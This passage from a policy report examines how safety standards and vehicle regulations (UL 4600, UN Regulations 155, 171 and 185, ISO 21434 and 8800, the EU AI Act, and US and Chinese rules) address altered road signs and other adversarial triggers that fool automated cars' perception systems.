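UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and its lists of prompts as incomplete. It expects design teams to add whatever is relevant to their vehicle. A developer therefore can't justify ignoring a trigger because no prompt mentions it.

For triggers that the design team also misses, UL 4600 relies on safety performance indicators (SPIs), monitored both in testing and on the road. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. For example, a camera's 1% miss rate for pedestrians is a metric, and it becomes an SPI once the developer has worked out what miss rate the rest of the car can tolerate. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and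 the developer has to find out why and correct the vehicle, the argument or both.

One incident doesn't always cross a threshold. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A fleet whose true incident rate was exactly at this limit would still have a 63% chance of at least one incident in that distance, if incidents are independent. Four or more incidents would be a much stronger warning, since the chance of that is about 2%.

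UL 4600 accepts indicators that count past harm, such as crashes, but it also requires leading indicators, which detect problems before anyone gets hurt. An example might be the share of mapped stop signs that cars' cameras miss as they drive past.

The design of such an indicator strongly affects whether it would reveal a local trigger. Suppose a fleet passes a million stop signs a day and its cameras miss 0.1% of them, or 1,000. Someone then alters one sign, and all 50 cars that pass it that day miss it. The fleet's miss rate rises from 0.1% to 0.105%, too little to notice. If the company counted misses for each sign separately, 50 out of 50 at one junction would stand out.

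Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), several of whom work for companies in the Volkswagen group, examine the weaknesses of this approach in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. They note that an indicator can stay within its threshold while the claim it monitors is false, and that a large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all. A warning may also come too late to prevent harm. They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves, for example by flagging any crash that happened without a warning from a lower-level indicator. That would expose a gap in the monitoring, though only after the crash.

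According to Ratiu and colleagues, a company that gets a warning can lower its vehicles' speeds, close off part of the service area, change the software and its training data or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet. UL 4600 also requires developers to consider whether a software update needs new indicators.

### A sample argument about a stop sign

UL 4600 doesn't dictate how a developer should argue that an altered stop sign does not lead to unacceptable risk. The table sketches one possible argument for a robotaxi with a detailed map. It isn't taken from any company's safety case.

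| Step in the argument | Evidence the developer would need | What public evidence offers |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops for the altered signs the developer has tried | Miss rates over whole approaches, at different speeds and in different light and weather | Tests mostly on research models and driver-assistance cars |
| The car also stops for alterations nobody has tried | Attacks by an independent team that knows the defences, or a mathematical guarantee | Results that vary widely between models, and guarantees limited to small patches |
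| If the camera misses the sign, the map makes the car stop | Records of map errors and delays, and simulations with the sign deleted from the camera's output | Little, because it depends on each company's map |
| If the car enters the junction anyway, it avoids other traffic | Track tests and simulations with crossing vehicles, including partly hidden ones | Good reason to expect lidar and radar to help, but few tests of this case |
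| The company notices repeated misses and acts in time | Trials of the monitoring, with the time from the first miss to the response | Recall files showing fast updates, some followed by more incidents |

The claim about untried alterations has the least support. Klemenc and Trittenbach's method shows why it is so hard to establish. They calculate the probability of damage as

$$P_{\text{damage}} = P(\text{success}) \times P(\text{undetected} \mid \text{success}),$$

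where "success" means that an attack changes the model's answer, and "undetected" means that no person or program spots it. To estimate the probability of success, the developer runs the attacks that an opponent is likely to use. The method can compare two networks, but an attack that nobody has invented can't be on the list.

A sensible developer would try not to rely on that claim at all. The safety case could assume that the camera misses every altered sign and put the weight on the map and on avoiding a collision. Let $e$ be the number of altered stop signs a car meets per kilometre, $m$ the probability that the map fails to stop the car, and $c$ the probability that running the sign leads to a crash. The crash rate is then

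$$r = e\,m\,c.$$

With invented figures of one altered sign per 100,000 kilometres, $m = 1\%$ and $c = 2\%$, the rate is one crash per 500 million kilometres. The developer would still have to argue that this rate is acceptable.

The map may not help with a stop sign that workers put up last week, in which case $m$ is close to 1 and the risk per encounter is 100 times higher than estimated. The developer also cannot control how many signs other people alter. The argument therefore still needs monitoring to check whether $e$ is rising and whether the map is as reliable as the developer assumed.

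### Most of the tested cars fall outside

The published tests on production cars involve functions that a driver supervises, such as sign reading and lane centering. UL 4600 doesn't cover whether a human can supervise a vehicle effectively, or arguments that rely on a driver to reduce the risk, so it can't be used to assess Tesla's usual reply to such tests, that drivers must pay attention.

UL 4600 partly covers Level 3 cars, which can hand control back to a driver. In one of UL's examples, a car is supposed to give the driver ten seconds' warning. The standard covers a fault that makes the warning shorter, but not whether ten seconds is long enough.

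A safety case under UL 4600 would also have to identify the car's reliance on answers from remote staff, such as the worker whose wrong answer led a Waymo past a school bus in Austin. But the standard doesn't specify how to ensure those answers are correct.

The boundary between driver-assistance cars and robotaxis may be less clear in practice. XPeng says one driving model can serve both. If so, a trigger that fools the supervised car is relevant evidence for the robotaxi's safety case. Koopman told a congressional hearing in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that regulations for automated vehicles should also include partially automated features.

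### Voluntary, and assessed in private

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard, and companies can keep their safety cases secret. Conformance requires a self-assessment by the development team and an independent assessment, but the independent assessor may work for the same company. There is no certificate, and Koopman told Mobility Engineering that only the people "in the room" know that an assessor has signed off.

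In *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021, Koopman responds to the common objection that a standard would come too early and lock in outdated technology. He says UL 4600 requires no specific technology and that UL can update it whenever necessary. He also says developers need not reveal technical information to the public or to outside firms, because an assessment report states how far the company conforms without disclosing the safety case.

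Keeping a safety case secret should reassure companies more than the public. The secrecy has some justification, because a detailed account of which altered signs fool a car would help an attacker. But it also prevents outsiders from judging how thorough the argument about altered signs is.

Since its second edition, UL 4600 has required the independent assessor to examine the technical substance of the safety case as well as its form, according to Koopman, who wrote *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022). He has encouraged companies to use an outside firm for this, though the standard still leaves the choice to them.

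Public support for the standard is easier to find than proof of conformance. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of Koopman's company Edge Case Research, listed Aurora, Baidu, Intel, Nissan and Uber's self-driving unit among the standard's industry supporters, but a company can support a standard without following it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls UL 4600 a "suggested standard" and describes Waymo's approach without claiming that it conforms. Companies don't have to announce conformance, so the lack of a claim doesn't show that a company fails to conform.

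In *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Koopman himself asks whether conformance to safety standards should remain voluntary. In July 2026, the US government was still working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

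## Which rules cover a trigger placed on purpose?

The main vehicle rules in force in December 2026 do not clearly require car makers to test their cars against manipulated signs or road markings. The closest rule is a UN cybersecurity regulation that requires makers to assess a list of threats and "any other relevant risk". The list doesn't mention signs or markings, so whether the regulation covers an altered sign depends largely on whether the maker and the approval authority consider it a relevant risk.

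Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign doesn't break into a computer, send the car a message or touch the car. The sticker therefore fits awkwardly under cybersecurity rules, which mostly cover intrusions. But a deliberate attack isn't an ordinary driving condition either, and ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. UL 4600 covers malicious physical acts, but it is voluntary and leaves out driver assistance.

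### The UN's list of cyber threats

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is the current text of the cybersecurity regulation from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments agree on vehicle rules. It applies to vehicles with at least one electronic control unit, so it covers both driver assistance and driverless systems. In countries that apply it, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it.

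The regulation defines cybersecurity as the condition in which vehicles and their functions are "protected from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A sticker on a road sign threatens a vehicle function, reading signs, without touching the camera, which is an electronic component. The regulation defines a threat broadly, as "a potential cause of an unwanted incident", but doesn't specify what makes a threat "cyber", so its definitions don't settle whether the sticker is a cyber threat.

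An annex lists the threats that every maker must consider and the countermeasures for each. Four entries come close to covering an altered sign.

| Listed threat | Listed countermeasure | How well it fits an altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed messages, for example from other vehicles or navigation satellites | Check that messages are authentic | Poorly, because a painted sign has nothing to authenticate |
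| "Accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source" | The same check | The words fit, but the entry concerns communication channels |
| "Interference with short range wireless systems or sensors" | Security controls on systems with remote access | Better for light aimed at a camera than for a sticker |
| "Manipulation of the information collected by a sensor" | Measures against unauthorised access | The words fit, but the example is a magnet used on a gearbox sensor |

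None of these countermeasures would help a car read a defaced stop sign. Comparing data from different sources would be more useful, but the annex lists that measure elsewhere, as a defense against people who falsify records such as a car's mileage. Governments voted 35 to none in 2023 to revise the examples of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The current examples still concern messages.

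*Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gao's master's thesis, supported by the Dutch vehicle authority, calls Regulation 155's coverage of adversarial attacks on sensors "somewhat limited". That seems right about the regulation's list, but the list is only a minimum. Once a maker accepts that altered signs are a relevant risk, the regulation requires it to protect against them proportionately, test whether the protection works, and monitor cars already on the road. If the listed countermeasures aren't sufficient, the maker has to find another. It must also report to the authority at least once a year, including on new attacks.

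The first step is the weak point. An authority must refuse approval if the maker ignored a listed threat. Before it could refuse approval over an unlisted threat, it would have to decide that the risk was relevant and that the assessment was incomplete without it.

### How a security engineer would rate a sticker

ISO/SAE 21434, the industry standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, describes how to do such an assessment. Engineers list what needs protecting, work out how someone might attack it, and rate the possible harm and how feasible the attack is. They combine the two ratings into a risk level, then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

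Unlike test driving, this approach can deal with a sticker that no one has put up yet. Engineers ask how much time, skill, inside knowledge and equipment an attacker would need. Printing a pattern takes little equipment, and anyone can reach a roadside sign. Designing a pattern that works on a particular car may take far more skill.

The rating is also uncertain because engineers can't tell from a neural network's design which patterns will fool it. The attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars, for example, worked either every time or never. Gao argues that the standard's general method may miss this unpredictability and should deal specifically with the statistical nature of machine learning. A maker that follows the standard can still rate the attack wrongly if it doesn't test the actual network.

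### Standards for AI and automated driving

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, focuses on the AI model. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a complement to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The specification recommends that developers follow its guidelines whenever a safety-critical component contains an AI model, particularly if the model's behaviour could directly cause the risk. Under this approach, the source of a bad input matters less than whether the model's errors can hurt someone.

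The term "safety-critical" could still exclude many of the functions that researchers have attacked. ISO 26262 rates hazards by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. The standard requires no special safety measures for hazards with the lowest rating, QM ("quality management"). Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chip maker Qualcomm, say engineers often wrongly assume that QM components can't cause SOTIF hazards either.

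Their example is a level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Perception might misclassify a road as suitable and switch the system on. The researchers rated this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible. Their separate SOTIF analysis found that it could cause severe injuries and that drivers could normally, but not always, control it, so it needed further work. The QM rating seems too lenient, since the paper's table allows QM for that combination of severity and controllability only if the situation is uncommon. A maker could use similar reasoning to treat a sign reader as unimportant to safety, and then never apply the AI specification to it.

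ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing level 3 and 4 systems. It discusses how cybersecurity overlaps with their safety, so it is a natural place to deal with altered signs. But the guidance isn't binding, and it wouldn't apply to the level 2 cars that researchers have tested.

### The new UN rules for automated driving

Governments approved the first global rules for automated driving systems at a UN meeting in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules are in two documents with largely the same technical content, because countries belong to different treaties. GlobalAutoRegs identifies them as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26.

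Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, which started a six-month period for objections. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object by the end of January 2027, the regulation will be adopted and take effect. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The global technical regulation is a template, and each country can choose whether to write it into its own law.

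Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the draft rules cover systems at level 3 and above. They rely on a safety case instead of fixed test procedures. The maker must show that the system is at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", and regulators check that its scenarios cover "reasonably foreseeable conditions". The maker must also build in cybersecurity, monitor vehicles in use and report significant safety events.

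"Reasonably foreseeable" probably covers altered signs as a general type. Researchers have published attacks on sign recognition since 2017, and graffiti on signs is much older, so a maker could hardly claim that a defaced stop sign was unforeseeable. The phrase may not cover a particular pattern that nobody has tried, because the maker could argue that it tested a reasonable range of altered signs and had no way of foreseeing this one.

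The comparison with a human driver may turn out to be the stronger requirement. Most of the attacks in the research leave signs that people can still read, so a careful driver would still stop at an altered stop sign. A car that drives through has done worse than the driver it is supposed to match, whether or not anyone foresaw the pattern. The comparison is more lenient when people would misread the altered sign too, as Mobileye said they would with McAfee's speed limit sign. However, one bad result doesn't show that a system is less safe overall, because it may do better than people in many other situations.

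Governments are still working out how to interpret the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the accompanying guidance covers performance in normal, critical and failure situations, as well as safety cases and the credibility of simulations. A working group is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 to discuss topics including the safety-case and monitoring provisions. The guidance would be a sensible place to specify whether a scenario list must include manipulated signs.

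### What EU law adds

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets performance requirements and tests for fully automated vehicles. Because these systems are complex, it also requires the maker to provide documents showing that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" to occupants and other road users. That wording doesn't distinguish between risks from dirt and risks from an attacker. Gao found that the rule, like UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, did not specifically address adversarial robustness.

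Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it calls adversarial examples. A sticker designed to fool a sign detector fits that description well.

But Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars. The Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of its requirements. The Commission must instead take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. Article 15 can therefore affect car makers only through those new rules, and "take into account" gives the Commission considerable freedom in writing them.

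### Driver assistance

Most published attacks on production cars have targeted driver assistance. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, covers level 2 systems, which control both steering and speed. It does not cover a sign reader that only changes the dashboard display.

The introduction to the regulation says that such a system "may not be capable of recognizing certain environmental conditions" and that the driver is expected to stay in control. Some requirements say only that a system "shall aim to" do something, because outside disturbances can affect the result. A manufacturer could cite these passages to defend a car that followed false lane marks. Tesla told the researchers at Keen Lab something similar.

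The same introduction undermines that defence by warning that the better a system works, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it. Makers must therefore monitor whether drivers are paying attention, though UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring can't directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. Approval involves an audit of the maker's documents, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring of cars in use. An authority could ask about altered signs and markings at any of these stages, but the introduction doesn't mention either.

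Monitoring may miss the kind of error that researchers have demonstrated. The regulation defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision in which someone needs medical help or an airbag or similar device deploys. If a car followed a false line into an empty oncoming lane, the event wouldn't meet that definition, though it could still count as an "occurrence", a broader category that includes other safety-related events.

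### The United States and China

The United States does not approve vehicles before sale. Makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can act afterwards if a vehicle has a safety defect. As of May 2026, there was no federal safety rule for automated driving systems, according to Inside Global Tech. In January, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft global regulation, partly to decide how it might relate to future American rules. According to a Federal Register notice (2026), many existing standards suited the technology of the 1970s or 1980s, and some have not kept up with today's vehicles.

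The clearest official statement about altered signs is in non-binding American guidance. NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) advises manufacturers to consider the risk of sensor manipulation and lists "road sign modification" as an example. The regulator therefore treats an altered sign as a cybersecurity matter, while the UN's threat list leaves it unclear whether it is one.

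NHTSA's power over defects may matter more than the guidance. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, although the company knew of no real attack. So a weakness can lead to a recall even if only researchers have exploited it. But the researchers broke into the Jeep's computers, and it's unclear whether NHTSA would treat a car that misreads a doctored sign the same way.

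China's industry ministry is speeding up mandatory standards for level 3 and 4 systems, with more detailed technical requirements than the global regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that in June the standard had been drafted and was awaiting approval. The standard includes standardised test scenarios, but these could expose a weakness only if they contain altered signs, which neither report mentions.

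Driver assistance is the more urgent subject in China because, according to 王, over 60% of new cars there have advanced driver assistance. The ministry published a draft mandatory standard for level 2 systems in September 2025. The standards for levels 3 and 4 would not cover anything it omits.

### Security or safety?

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial triggers should be handled as a security or a safety problem. Yan and Yin describe them as a security risk, giving the example of a maliciously modified traffic sign, but also discuss the connection with SOTIF. The French project PRISSMA includes adversarial examples in a report on cyber threats, along with the threat list from Regulation 155. Klemenc and Trittenbach, however, read ISO 21448 as requiring developers to assess adversarial attacks, despite the standard's exclusions. Abrecht and colleagues also discuss them as a safety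 concern.

The choice affects what a carmaker does when an outside team reports that a mark keeps its cars from detecting stop signs. A security team would ask who might use the mark, how hard it is to make and how much harm it could do. It could reasonably argue that anyone who wants to cause a crash can just remove the sign, and so accept the risk and watch for real attacks.

A safety team would ask why the detector failed, and whether dirt, leaves or ordinary stickers could cause the same failure. If they could, the team would have to treat the failure as a triggering condition, show that the remaining risk was acceptable and perhaps change the design, even if no attacker ever used the mark.

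The security view has practical advantages because security teams already have procedures for confidential reports and urgent fixes, and they are used to opponents who adapt. A safety team could not test every possible pattern.

The best argument for the safety view is that the same weakness can often be triggered by accident. Becker and colleagues listed skid marks as a possible cause of the kind of error that sent the Tesla into the oncoming lane. If the maker treats the Tesla result as a security issue and decides that an attack is unlikely, it may never fix an error that worn paint could also cause.

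Security analysis is better suited to judging how likely a car is to meet a deliberate trigger, and safety testing to judging how the car would respond. A maker that uses only one has to guess at the other part of the risk, so it makes sense to use both. The worst outcome would be for the safety team to pass a report of such a trigger to the security team because it describes an attack, and for the security team to reject it because no system was hacked.

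Gao proposes that the UN and EU regulations explicitly require makers to evaluate adversarial robustness in depth before they apply for approval. This would stop either team from leaving the problem to the other. Regulators would also have to decide which attacks to include, and a fixed list would soon be out of date.

### The person with the sticker

Laws against tampering with signs apply to whoever does it, whether or not a car is fooled. California's Vehicle Code, for example, bans people from defacing official traffic signs or attaching anything to them without authority. It also bans unofficial signs that imitate official ones or are meant to direct traffic. That ban would probably cover printed commands like those in the CHAI study if someone displayed them beside a road.

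These laws are harder to apply to newer triggers. A court would have to decide whether one of Ma and colleagues' street-art images "resembles" a sign if no human driver would think so. An infrared laser attaches nothing to the sign and leaves no visible mark. Britain's Road Traffic Act avoids some of these difficulties by making it an offence to interfere with traffic equipment, or to cause something to be on or over a road, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. But a prosecutor might have to show that a reasonable person would know how a faint pattern affects a neural network.

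Such laws may deter pranks, but they don't make a car better at reading signs, and the police can't enforce them until they notice that someone has altered a sign.

### Do makers call it a vulnerability?

In the best-documented cases, makers have mostly not treated these findings as security vulnerabilities, as the replies from Tesla and Mobileye showed. Tesla excluded such findings from its bug bounty programme.

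A company can choose what its bug bounty covers, but that choice doesn't determine its legal duties. Regulation 155 defines a vulnerability as a weakness "that can be exploited by one or more threats", and a detector that reliably misses signs with a certain mark has such a weakness. If an approval authority accepted that the mark was a cyber threat, the maker would have to deal "within a reasonable timeframe" with any vulnerability that needed a response.
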